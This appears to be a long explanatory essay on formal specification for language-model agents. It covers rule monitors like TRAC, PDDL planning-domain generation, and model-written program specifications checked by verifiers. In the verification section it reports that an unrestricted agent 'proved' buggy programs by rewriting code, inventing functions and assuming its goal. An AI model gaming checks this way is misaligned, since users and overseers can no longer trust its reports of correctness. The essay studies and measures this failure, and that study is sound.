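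In one trial, a robot had to turn off the living-room light without knowing which switch controlled it. It pressed one, went to look, found the light still on, and pressed the other, which worked. Another robot guessed that a microwave button added 10 seconds, saw that it added 5, and corrected its model before setting the timer. Planners that tested their hypotheses succeeded more often than planners that treated them as facts.

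HUME still needs a goal that it can express in structured logic and check with its sensors. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the instruction mentions every missing concept. HUME can add "veggie" because the user said it. The instruction to escalate distressed customers mentions distress, so a similar system could create that term and look for evidence in the messages. It wouldn't create "recalled" from an instruction to handle returns. The researchers hope to learn unmentioned concepts from failures, but a failure may not be visible at the refund desk, since every tool call in the kettle case returns a success message.

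### How labelling errors accumulate

TRAC's guarantee that a reported violation is real depends on perfect labels. Alamdari and colleagues measured the labelling accuracy of six language models, ranging from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy was 98–99% in a simulated science laboratory, 87–99% in a cooking game and 77–79% in a delivery-planning problem.

The delivery results are odd because the largest models did no better than the smallest. The prompt asked whether an action satisfied a proposition, but some of the delivery rules depend on whether part of a truck is free, which depends on earlier actions. The models may therefore have lacked information that even a more capable model would need, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

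Even if errors are rare, the chance of at least one grows with the number of labels. If each label is correct with probability a, and errors are independent, all n labels are correct with probability aⁿ.

| Accuracy per label | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 8% | 0.7% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
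| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A monitor that tracks three propositions over 20 steps needs 60 labels. At 99% accuracy per label, all 60 are correct in only 55% of runs.

A wrong label doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict, which helps explain why, even in the delivery problem, TRAC beat models that judged the whole log. Once an agent has verified a customer, for example, mislabelling a later verification doesn't affect the identity rule. The experiments also used a version of TRAC that resets a rule after each violation. Without this reset, one false alarm could mark the rest of a run as a violation.

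The effect of a labelling error depends on the formula. Suppose that 5% of the shop's customers are distressed, that every customer writes 20 messages, and that the labeller wrongly marks 2% of calm messages as distressed. The chance of at least one false alarm in a calm conversation is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the distress rule requires escalation after a single alarm. Suppose also that each distressed customer shows distress in three messages and that the labeller misses each of these 20% of the time. It then misses all three 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Out of 1,000 customers, the shop would escalate almost all of the 50 who are distressed, along with about 316 who are calm.

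The shop could require two marked messages before escalating. It would then escalate fewer calm customers, about 57, but would miss about four distressed ones instead of fewer than one. The right choice depends on the cost of a colleague's time and the harm that may come to a distressed customer the shop misses.

These figures are also correct only if errors are independent, which is unlikely. A labeller that misses the distress in one politely worded message will probably miss it in that customer's other messages too, so the real miss rate could be much closer to 20% than to 0.8%.

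A formula therefore still guarantees a correct verdict about the labels, but that verdict is guaranteed to be right about the customer only if the labels are right. The shop can get a weaker guarantee about the customer, because the chance of any wrong label is at most the sum of the individual error rates, whether or not the errors are independent. To guarantee that this chance stays below 1% over 20 messages, the labeller would need an average error rate below 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require it to label about 6,000 test messages without a mistake. I doubt that experienced supervisors would agree that consistently about who is distressed.

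Separating the labels from the formula is still useful. TRAC records the steps that led to each verdict, so a reviewer can find the message that the labeller misread. If a model judges the whole conversation at once, the reviewer will find it harder to tell whether the model misread a message or lost track of the order of events.

### What a term refers to

A perfect labeller may be impossible even in principle. In *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025) show that what a formula can specify depends on whether its propositions refer to the true state of the world, to the robot's actions and observations, or to the robot's knowledge. Here, knowledge means the set of states consistent with what the robot has done and observed.

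In one example, a robot without sensors starts somewhere in a corridor of ten cells and has to visit cell 1, the leftmost. The formula F x₁ specifies this task in terms of states, where x₁ means "the robot is in cell 1". No formula about the robot's actions and observations can specify it. If the robot never makes more left moves than right moves, it succeeds if it started in cell 1 but fails if it started in cell 2. The record of its actions is the same in both cases, so no program that reads only the record can tell them apart. A formula about the robot's knowledge can't either, because that knowledge comes from the same record.

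A task can also need a term for observations when the specification only has terms for states. Another robot has a sensor that reports its distance from the wall but sometimes gets the sign wrong, and its task is to obtain a negative reading. A formula about observations can specify this easily, but a formula about states can't, because the robot could follow the same path twice and get a negative reading on one run but only positive readings on the other.

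A third robot starts in one of two places that look alike and has to find out which one it is in. A formula about observations or knowledge can specify this task, but a formula about states can't, because the robot could again follow the same path without ever getting a clear sensor reading.

Sakçak and colleagues also proved that a formula about actions and observations can specify any task that a formula about knowledge can. Their proofs cover robots with finitely many states, actions and observations, but the argument from identical records applies more widely.

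"The customer is distressed" describes a state of the world. A distressed customer and a calm one could send exactly the same messages, and no labeller that reads only those messages could be right about both. A better language model would make fewer avoidable mistakes but couldn't remove this one. The shop could instead write a rule about observations, such as "escalate whenever a trained supervisor who read the conversation would judge the customer to be distressed." A labeller can apply that rule using only the transcript, at least if supervisors agree. The rule is also fairer to the agent, which can respond only to what it sees.

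The identity rule already works this way. "Verified" means that a lookup recorded in the trace succeeded, not that the person typing is the account holder. GPT-OSS-20B's lookup succeeded even for an invented "John Doe". Designers could formalize identity checks because shops and banks had long ago agreed on which observations count as proof of identity. The shop would have to decide for itself which observations count as distress.

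## Can language models write planning goals and domains?

A planner needs the goal, the starting facts, and the effects of every available action written in a formal language, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). Few people outside planning research can write PDDL. If language models could write it reliably, the refund desk's manager could describe a task in English and have a planner work out the steps.

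### A refund in PDDL

PDDL divides a task between two files. The domain file defines the predicates and actions, which stay the same from one task to the next. A minimal one for the refund desk could look like this:

```
(define (domain refund-desk)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types customer order)
  (:predicates
    (placed ?c - customer ?o - order)
    (verified ?c - customer)
    (refunded ?o - order)
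    (confirmed ?o - order))
  (:action verify
    :parameters (?c - customer)
    :effect (verified ?c))
  (:action refund
    :parameters (?c - customer ?o - order)
    :precondition (and (placed ?c ?o) (verified ?c))
    :effect (refunded ?o))
  (:action confirm
    :parameters (?o - order)
    :precondition (refunded ?o)
    :effect (confirmed ?o)))
```

A word that starts with a question mark is a variable. An action's preconditions must hold before it can happen, and its effects hold afterwards. The problem file describes one case:

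```
(define (problem lamp-refund)
  (:domain refund-desk)
  (:objects ana - customer  lamp - order)
  (:init (placed ana lamp))
  (:goal (and (refunded lamp) (confirmed lamp))))
```

A state is the set of facts that are currently true. This case starts with a single fact, that Ana placed the order for the lamp. If a state s contains all of an action's preconditions, taking the action leads to the state

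(s \ D) ∪ A

where D contains the facts that the action makes false and A the facts that it makes true. (D is empty for all three actions here.) The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a state containing both goal facts. It finds `verify ana`, `refund ana lamp` and `confirm lamp`. The goal doesn't ask for an identity check, but the planner includes one because `refund` needs a verified customer and only `verify` can supply one.

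Suppose Ana writes that she has already been through verification, and a language model adds `(verified ana)` to the starting facts. The file still parses and the planner still finds a plan, but it refunds the lamp without checking who Ana is. A plan validator will approve the plan because it checks it against the same faulty file. Leaving `(confirmed lamp)` out of the goal would be just as hard to notice, since the planner would find a shorter plan that sends no message.

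Translating a request into a goal is the easiest task for a language model, because it only has to match the request to existing predicates. To write the whole problem file, it also has to list every relevant object and starting fact. Creating the domain is hardest, because the model has to select which facts to represent and define how each action changes them.

### Leaving the search to a planner

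In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) split the work between a language model and a planner. A human expert wrote the domain file once. For each new task, GPT-4 translated an English description into a problem file, the planner Fast Downward searched for a plan, and GPT-4 translated the plan back into English.

They tried this on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The combination solved 97 of the 140 tasks, while GPT-4 solved 24 when it wrote the plans itself. Without a worked example of a description and its problem file, the combination solved none. In one such attempt, GPT-4 invented a predicate called `empty` and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table.

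Most failures with the example also came from missing starting facts. In a domain where robots paint floor tiles, GPT-4 left out connections between tiles. Under the closed-world assumption, the planner treated those tiles as unconnected, and all 20 tasks failed. A user would at least notice this error, because the planner returns no plan.

### The source of the 24.8–34.2% figure

*Planetarium*, a benchmark by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), tests whether a model can write a PDDL problem file when it already has the domain file. Dantas and colleagues cite its finding that only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL are semantically correct to support their claim that specification is the bottleneck.

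Their checker turns the model's file and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts, adds any fact that must be true whenever the goal is met, and looks for a renaming of the objects that makes the two graphs identical. In the refund example, the checker would accept `(confirmed lamp)` alone as the goal, because the agent can confirm a refund only after making it, but would reject `(refunded lamp)` alone.

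Of the files GPT-4o produced, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. Gemma 2 27B, a small open model trained on the benchmark, reached 34.2%. The two correctness rates therefore come from different models under different conditions, and both models are now more than two years old.

Some of the errors were also less serious than the figure suggests. Two of the benchmark's three domains have no object types, but the models kept declaring them, probably because published versions of those domains often include them. Accuracy rose considerably when the checker ignored types.

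*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium tasks. On the first attempt, with no worked example, GPT-5.5 wrote a semantically correct file for 93.2% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 for 96.7%. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini managed only 18.3%, so the tasks were not unusually easy. The old figure is badly out of date for what Planetarium measures.

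### Files that pass every check

Rosa and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when there is no reference file, as in real use. Their system accepts a problem file if it parses, fits the domain, has a plan that a validator approves, and matches the English description according to a language model. If a check fails, the system can use feedback to revise the file up to twice. The researchers then compared the final files with references that had been withheld from the system.

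The table shows results when the prompt includes one worked example. A file matches the reference if both have the same objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to optimize, even if the objects' names differ.

| Tasks | GPT-5.5, accepted | GPT-5.5, matches reference | Opus 4.7, accepted | Opus 4.7, matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 98% | 91% | 100% | 97% |
| Depots, logistics and satellites | 100% | 98% | 100% | 67% |
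| Tasks with durations or numerical quantities | 97% | 13% | 100% | 22% |

The last row may overstate the errors, because a file can differ from the reference and still describe the right task. When Opus 4.7 had no worked example, all of its final Planetarium files were semantically correct, but only 77% matched the reference in this stricter sense. Rosa and colleagues had no semantic checker for tasks with durations or quantities, so it isn't clear how many of the unmatched files were wrong.

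Some files that the system accepts leave out part of the task. In one task, a planetary rover had to sample soil, report the result and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a file that required only the report. The system accepted the file, although a plan with ten unnecessary recharges would satisfy it.

The language model that reviewed the files was supposed to catch this, but the researchers agreed with only 13 of the 24 decisions they checked. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. In one case it objected that a crate could not be both "clear" and on top of another crate, although "clear" in that domain means only that nothing is on top of the crate. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and reviewed the files in that audit, so a stronger reviewer may do better.

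Feedback can also make a good file worse. Without a worked example, GPT-4.1-mini matched the reference on the depot, logistics and satellite tasks 67% of the time before revision and 57% after. A shop using such a system would still want a person to read the starting facts and the goal, especially before letting an agent spend money.

### Goals that the domain cannot express

In those experiments, the domain contained every term the task needed, but users may ask for goals that a domain cannot express. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planners to test video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had no experience of PDDL and had not seen the domain files. The domains could express only 45 of the 90 goals.

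Six models from 2025 received the domain, a list of objects and one goal at a time. They had to write the goal in PDDL or explain why they couldn't. The prompt listed four possible obstacles: planning goals in general might be unable to express the request, the domain might lack the right predicates, a necessary object might not exist, or the request might be too ambiguous. The models gave the right kind of answer for 92% to 96% of the goals.

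Balyo and colleagues don't sort the inexpressible goals by cause, but the obstacle is often easy to see:

| What the goal involves | Example |
|---|---|
| A time limit | Eliminate two opponents within ten seconds |
| An action that the domain leaves out | Hide under a staircase |
| A comparison | Check that soldiers take less time to build at a higher technology level |
| A probability | Check that a rifleman wins half of all shootouts against another rifleman |
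| A claim about what can never happen | Check that nobody can reach research level 8 before level 6 |
| An ambiguous word | Build an army of five "tanks" when there are several kinds |

The vocabulary has no predicate for the missing action, but a designer could add one. A basic PDDL goal can't express the research rule, because such a goal describes only the final state. Temporal logic can express the rule for a single run as ¬level8 W level6, which has the same form as the refund desk's identity rule. But to show that a player can never break the rule, a tester would have to examine every possible run.

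Each model formalized between two and four of the 45 inexpressible goals anyway. Balyo and colleagues don't report which ones, but in the time-limit example, a model might write a goal that requires only that both opponents be dead. The planner would find a way to kill them, perhaps five minutes apart, and the tester would think the game had passed a test that was never run. At the refund desk, a model could similarly turn "settle the complaint fairly" into `(refunded lamp)`.

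These errors were much more common with an earlier prompt that didn't explain why a goal might be inexpressible. A model that refused for a bad reason still got credit, because the researchers didn't check the explanations.

The benchmark also scored some expressible goals generously. One tester's request was to collect 40,000 resources "as fast as possible". The models could answer only with a goal clause, which can require 40,000 resources but can't specify speed. The benchmark counts this request as translatable, so a correct answer apparently had to leave out the tester's request for speed.

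### Inventing the domain

If the domain can't express a goal, somebody has to extend it or write a new one. *NL2Plan* (2024) describes an early system that writes both the domain and problem files from a few sentences. In five steps, a language model extracts the object types, arranges them in a hierarchy, lists the actions, defines each action, and writes the problem. A person or another model can give feedback to correct each step.

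*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) has a looser design. It gives a language-model agent tools for editing PDDL files, checking their syntax and running a planner, and lets the agent choose which to use next, for up to 50 rounds. Another tool calls a separate model, which receives the description and the proposed plan but not the PDDL, and checks the plan for steps that make no sense.

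The agent received an English description of the setting, the names of the actions and their essential parameters, and the objects, starting situation and goal. It received no predicates, preconditions or effects. For example, in a domain called Ring and Peg, it was told that a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs and can move, pick and place. It had to work out which facts to track and when each action was possible.

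Laule and colleagues also built NL-pddlgym, a benchmark of 711 problems in 23 domains, each with a simulator. They tested the agent on 106 problems from four domains. A run succeeded only if every action in the plan worked in the simulator and the final state met the goal, so a plan that was valid only under the agent's own rules would fail. The table compares PDDLCoder with their adaptation of NL2Plan and with a model that reasoned step by step and wrote the plan directly. All three used DeepSeek v4 Flash.

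| Domain | Problems | PDDLCoder | NL2Plan | Direct planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 20 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Hanoi | 20 | 75.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Ring and Peg | 30 | 93.3% | 33.3% | 96.7% |
| Satellite | 36 | 94.4% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| All | 106 | 89.6% | 45.3% | 74.5% |

PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems than direct planning, and its lead in Satellite alone was 14. Direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, where a planner's systematic search is most useful. However, PDDLCoder read about 70 times as much text per problem, which made it much more expensive to run. The researchers ran each problem only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Results also varied widely by model. With the same tools, Gemma 4 31b solved 61% of the problems and Llama 4 Scout solved none.

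Ring and Peg is the most informative domain, because Laule and colleagues created it for the benchmark and its description omits an important rule, that a ring cannot be taken from underneath another. A domain without that rule parses and has a solution, but its plans can fail in the simulator. When the researchers removed the tool that criticizes plans, PDDLCoder's success on Ring and Peg fell from 93% to 40%. Yet the same model nearly always followed the rule when it planned directly, so it was far more reliable at applying the rule in a plan than at including it in a domain.

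A successful plan doesn't show that the whole domain is right, and Laule and colleagues don't claim that it does. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, use a stricter measure. They take plans from the reference domain and from the generated one, and test each set in the other domain. The score is

½ (share of reference plans that work in the generated domain + share of generated plans that work in the reference domain)

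Suppose a model wrote the refund domain but left out the requirement that `refund` needs a verified customer. Every reference plan would still work, so the first share would be 1. If half of the generated plans skipped the identity check, the second share would be 0.5 and the score 0.75. A domain that was too strict would lower the first share instead.

With the best method tested for each model, the average score was 51% for DeepSeek's chat model, 66% for GPT-5-nano and 72% for GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini used the method that combined every kind of feedback, it produced a domain with a perfect score at least once in each of the eight settings, but in only 34 of 160 runs overall. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini are small models, and larger versions would probably do better.

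*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports higher numbers on an easier test. Its system wrote domains for ten settings from planning competitions, and a planner then solved 93% to 95% of the test problems. The exception was Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain with many conditions, where it solved only 33% to 47%. But "solved" here means that the planner found a plan under the generated rules, which is easier when a precondition is missing. The system's DeepSeek version missed 7% of the preconditions in an elevator domain, and the planner still solved every problem. Overall, the generated domains included 97% to 99% of the true preconditions and effects, though this measure doesn't penalize false ones that the model added.

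### Tasks that nobody has modelled

Almost all of these benchmarks start from a finished PDDL model. Rosa and colleagues produced some of their descriptions with software that filled in sentence templates from the reference files. Liu, Kong and their co-authors had a language model translate PDDL domains into English, then checked the results by hand. Whoever wrote the original domain had already decided which facts matter, and most of those decisions are included in the description given to the model being tested.

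Many of the domains are also familiar. Textbooks and websites have discussed block stacking for decades, so a model may be partly recalling a published domain. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues built 24 new domains to address this problem.

Oswald and colleagues' results suggest that language models are worse at writing new planning domains than classic ones. Without feedback, GPT-5-mini scored 80% and 72% in two classic domains but only 40% to 42% in three that the researchers had designed. The other two models showed a similar gap. With the fullest feedback, GPT-5-mini's scores in the new domains rose to between 68% and 82%, about as high as in the classic ones. However, this feedback came from plans and required actions that the researchers had derived from the correct domain, so it would not be available for a task that nobody has modelled.

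Even when a benchmark uses a new domain, its author writes the task descriptions already knowing the answer. Someone who built a refund benchmark without thinking of recalls would write descriptions that never mention them, and a model could get a perfect score without being tested on the recalled kettle. Balyo and colleagues' goals were closer to real use, because most of the game testers who wrote them didn't know what the domain contained. All 45 inexpressible goals came from two kinds of video game, while every goal listed for the four standard planning domains was expressible. The researchers balanced the numbers of expressible and inexpressible goals, so the set can't show how often ordinary requests fall outside a domain.

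A better test for the refund desk would use a few hundred real complaints. A model would write a domain from the first half, and experienced staff would then search the second half for facts that affected how they handled a case but can't be expressed in the domain.

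## Can language models turn a request into a program specification?

A PDDL goal describes how one task should end, while a program specification has to cover every input the program might receive, including those nobody thought of when requesting it. But programmers have decades of experience with such specifications and good tools for checking code against them, so if language models can formalize requests in any field, software should be one of the easier ones.

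### Two ways to remove duplicates

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Language models typically write the first program, which is wrong if the user wanted the second.

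A postcondition is a statement that must be true of the output when the program finishes. Lahiri writes one in Python for the second reading. In logical notation, with count(x) for the number of times x occurs in the input, it becomes

∀x ∈ result: count(x) = 1

∀x ∈ input: count(x) = 1 → x ∈ result

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, which rules out [1, 2, 3, 4]. The second requires the result to contain every such number. Together they distinguish the two readings, but they also accept [4, 3, 1, 1], because neither restricts the order of the result or forbids repeats.

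Lahiri calls the translation of an informal request into checkable specifications "intent formalization". The specifications can be more or less complete:

| Kind of specification | Example | How a program uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4] | Runs the code on that input |
| Code contract | The two lines above, written as Python assertions | Evaluates them whenever the code runs |
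| Logical contract | For every list, a number is in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input | Tries to prove it for all inputs |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description of a data format, in a notation made for data formats | Generates correct code from it |

A test is the easiest kind of specification for a user to read, but it covers only one input. A domain-specific language can cover everything, but only within its domain. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system whose agents translated the written standards for 20 network formats into such a language. A compiler then turned the translations into verified code for reading those formats.

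### Testing a specification with wrong answers

Test cases can help show whether a specification is wrong, even before anyone has written the code it describes. To test soundness, a program checks whether the specification accepts the known correct outputs. To test completeness, the program alters those outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects.

Lahiri applies this to a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The task was to find the elements that two lists, a and b, have in common. The specification forbade repeats in the result and required that

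∀x: x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but it would accept a program that always returns an empty list. The → requires everything in the result to be in both lists, but doesn't require the result to include everything the lists share. Replacing → with ↔ adds that requirement. The table applies both versions to the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

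| Output | With → | With ↔ |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3], the expected answer | Accepted | Accepted |
| [2, 3, 5] | Rejected | Rejected |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejected | Rejected |
| [2] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [3, 2] | Accepted | Accepted |

Both versions are sound on this example. Excluding the last row, the first version rejects two of the four wrong outputs and the second rejects all four. The last row is harder to score because [3, 2] is wrong only if the user cares about order. Altering outputs can show that a specification permits a particular output, but somebody still has to decide whether that output is acceptable.

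Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used the same method on their own benchmark, *VeriContest*, which contains 1,006 programming-contest problems with specifications, Rust code and proofs. A coding agent drafted most of the specifications and human experts reviewed them. The researchers then tested the postconditions with altered outputs and found 60 that were incomplete. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted the invalid answer [−9, −8].

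### What models can write

In 2024, Lahiri and colleagues tested postconditions written by language models on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught about one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's runs. GPT-4 wrote better postconditions than GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, but all three models are now very old.

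In the more recent VeriContest, each model had one attempt at each task and could not run a verifier and correct its mistakes. For the proof task, the model received a correct specification and correct code.

| Model | Code | Specification | Proof | All three from the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |

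GPT-5.5 wrote a working program for almost every problem but a correct specification for just over half. Many of the specification failures evidently didn't come from misreading the problem.

Proofs look like the bigger obstacle, but models improve at them quickly when a verifier returns error messages. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 14.5% after one round of repairs to 48.5% after ten. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that used such feedback, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, to verify 92.7% of the 782 programs in the DafnyBench benchmark. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that using the verifier as a training reward raised a model's success on held-out DafnyBench problems from 66.1% to 93.5%.

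But DafnyBench gives the model the specifications, as do six of the eight benchmarks compared in *P³* (2026). High scores on those six show that a model can satisfy a specification, but not that it can write one.

Agents with suitable tools may already be good at writing specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems in Lean, a language for writing mathematics and programs that a computer can check. Over two or three runs per problem, the agents wrote at least one arguably valid specification for 87.0% (Kimi K2.5) to 98.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the problems. However, these problems are simpler than VeriContest's, the agents themselves judged whether a specification was valid, and the researchers systematically inspected only Claude's work.

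CLEVER's official score was much lower. It requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a human-written reference, and Claude did this for 67 of the 161 problems. The reference was often at fault. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the references were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested model-written specifications on correct and altered outputs instead of comparing them with a reference. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score, 28%. But showing that a specification accepted a correct output required a formal proof, and even the best model at writing these proofs completed them for only 30% of the specifications written by human experts. The low scores therefore probably reflect the difficulty of the proofs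 at least as much as the quality of the specifications.

### Specifications that fit the wrong program

A verifier may reject a program because the program is wrong, the specification is wrong, or the proof is too hard to find. An agent that keeps making changes until the program passes may change the wrong thing.

Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, tested an agent on 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones. The agent had to translate each program and its postcondition into Dafny and prove that the program was correct. With no restrictions on what it could change, the agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In 57% of the false proofs, it had rewritten the code. In another 35%, it had restated the goal using library functions it had invented, and in the remaining 8%, it had assumed something it should have proved.

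Lahiri's alternative makes the agent translate the program and state the input conditions before it sees the goal, and then prevents it from changing them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this system gave the right verdict on 57% of the programs and the wrong one on 5%, and declined to answer for the rest. It wrongly refuted six correct programs, each time with an input that the program's description hadn't excluded. One description asked for "2^n modulo p" without requiring p to be positive, and the system tried p = −1. A buggy program that returned one more than the maximum of a list appeared correct because the agent had to define Python's `max` function in Dafny and copied the program's buggy loop into the definition.

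Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same danger in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 1,403 C programs, 903 of which were wrong. Three models wrote specifications from each program and its written requirement, without being told whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject a wrong program. The researchers' automatic test classified a specification as faithful for only 24% to 26% of the wrong programs.

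That figure is probably too low. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and their automatic test couldn't classify many of the more complex specifications. In a sample of 50 specifications from GPT-5.5, people judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic test recognized only 7.

Less often, a specification led the verifier to accept a wrong program, which is the most dangerous outcome. This happened with 33 of GPT-5.5's 727 syntactically valid specifications. In 27 of those cases, the specification reproduced the program's mistake, and in the other six it was too weak to expose it.

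One of the correct programs shows why copying the code is so effective. The task was to count the cells in a diamond that grows by a border of cells at each step, and the program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a postcondition requiring the result to equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier approved it at once. With the requirement as well, it defined the count step by step:

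c(1) = 1, and c(n) = c(n − 1) + 4(n − 1)

The two definitions agree, since the formula also grows by 4(n − 1) at each step, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof by induction. The second specification would have been much more useful because it could have exposed a wrong formula, while any formula the programmer wrote would have satisfied the first.

A high verification rate doesn't show that programs return the right answers. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reran an earlier system for verified code generation with Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on a set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as termination but not whether the answer was right. The system's prompt hadn't asked for postconditions, so the result shows a weakness in the metric, not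 the model. In the researchers' own system, every program had to satisfy a postcondition tied to a separate specification. Even so, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests, most likely because their specifications had missed part of the requirement.

### Why the user has to decide

In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) use two sets to explain the limit on automatic checking. U is the set of programs the user would accept, and S is the set of programs that satisfy the specification. The specification is sound if U ⊆ S and complete if S ⊆ U. A verifier can establish that a program belongs to S but not that it belongs to U, because U depends on what the user wants, and the only evidence of that is an imperfect description. For example, someone who asks for "a file at /some/path" hasn't specified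 its contents, its owner or who may read it.

Tests and reference solutions can stand in for the user only because somebody has already decided what the right outputs are. A second language model can point out an ambiguity or guess which of two readings is more common, but it can't determine which one this user meant if the request and its context fit both.

For 13 problems in CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues found that the agent's specification and the reference specification were different but equally defensible readings of the description. They then asked Claude to list every admissible reading of 105 problems for which it hadn't matched the reference in its previous run. It wrote 290 specifications, but only 15, covering 11 problems, were provably equivalent to the reference. Some of those references were wrong, but even a long list of sensible readings may not include the one the author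 intended.

Councilman and colleagues propose showing the user a formal query in language close to English. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for configuring computers. After the user confirms the query, a verifier checks the generated code against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier approved 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures don't show how often a user would notice a mistake in the query.

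People can usually judge an example more easily than a formula. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user a possible output and asks whether it is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, one question was whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user said no, which meant the result should contain no repeats, and TiCoder discarded the candidates that kept them.

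In one study, 15 professional developers accurately judged whether AI-generated code was correct 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% of the time without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

This saves effort because the user answers questions only where the answer matters. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining readings, so k answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ readings, or eight with three well-chosen questions. The refund desk could use the same approach for a rule about late parcels. Suppose checkout promised delivery by 3 May, a later email changed this to 6 May, and the parcel came on 5 May. Asking the manager whether that customer gets a refund would settle which date counts without requiring the manager to read temporal logic.

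But the questions can only reveal disagreements among the candidates. If a user wants to remove duplicates from a mailing list, every candidate may treat "Ana@example.com" and "ana@example.com" as different addresses. Nothing would then prompt TiCoder to ask about capital letters, and both addresses would stay on the list. A recalled kettle would go unnoticed in the same way if every candidate handled it as an ordinary return.

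### Tasks that come with a specification

Some tasks reach the model with the question of intent largely settled. A mathematician who wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes can state the theorem in Lean as

∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p

which means that for every natural number there is a larger prime. Lean's checker accepts only valid proofs of this statement, so a model can try thousands of approaches without anyone reading the failures. Mathematicians agreed on what "prime" means long before Lean existed.

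Somebody still has to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless statement about differences can be false or trivial. The errors in CLEVER's references show that people make mistakes when they write Lean specifications, but those references were based on informal requests for programs. A well-known conjecture usually has an exact formulation before anyone enters it into Lean, so it is harder to misread.

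A working program can also serve as a specification for its replacement. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. About 64 copies of the model ran at once, and the translation cost around $165,000.

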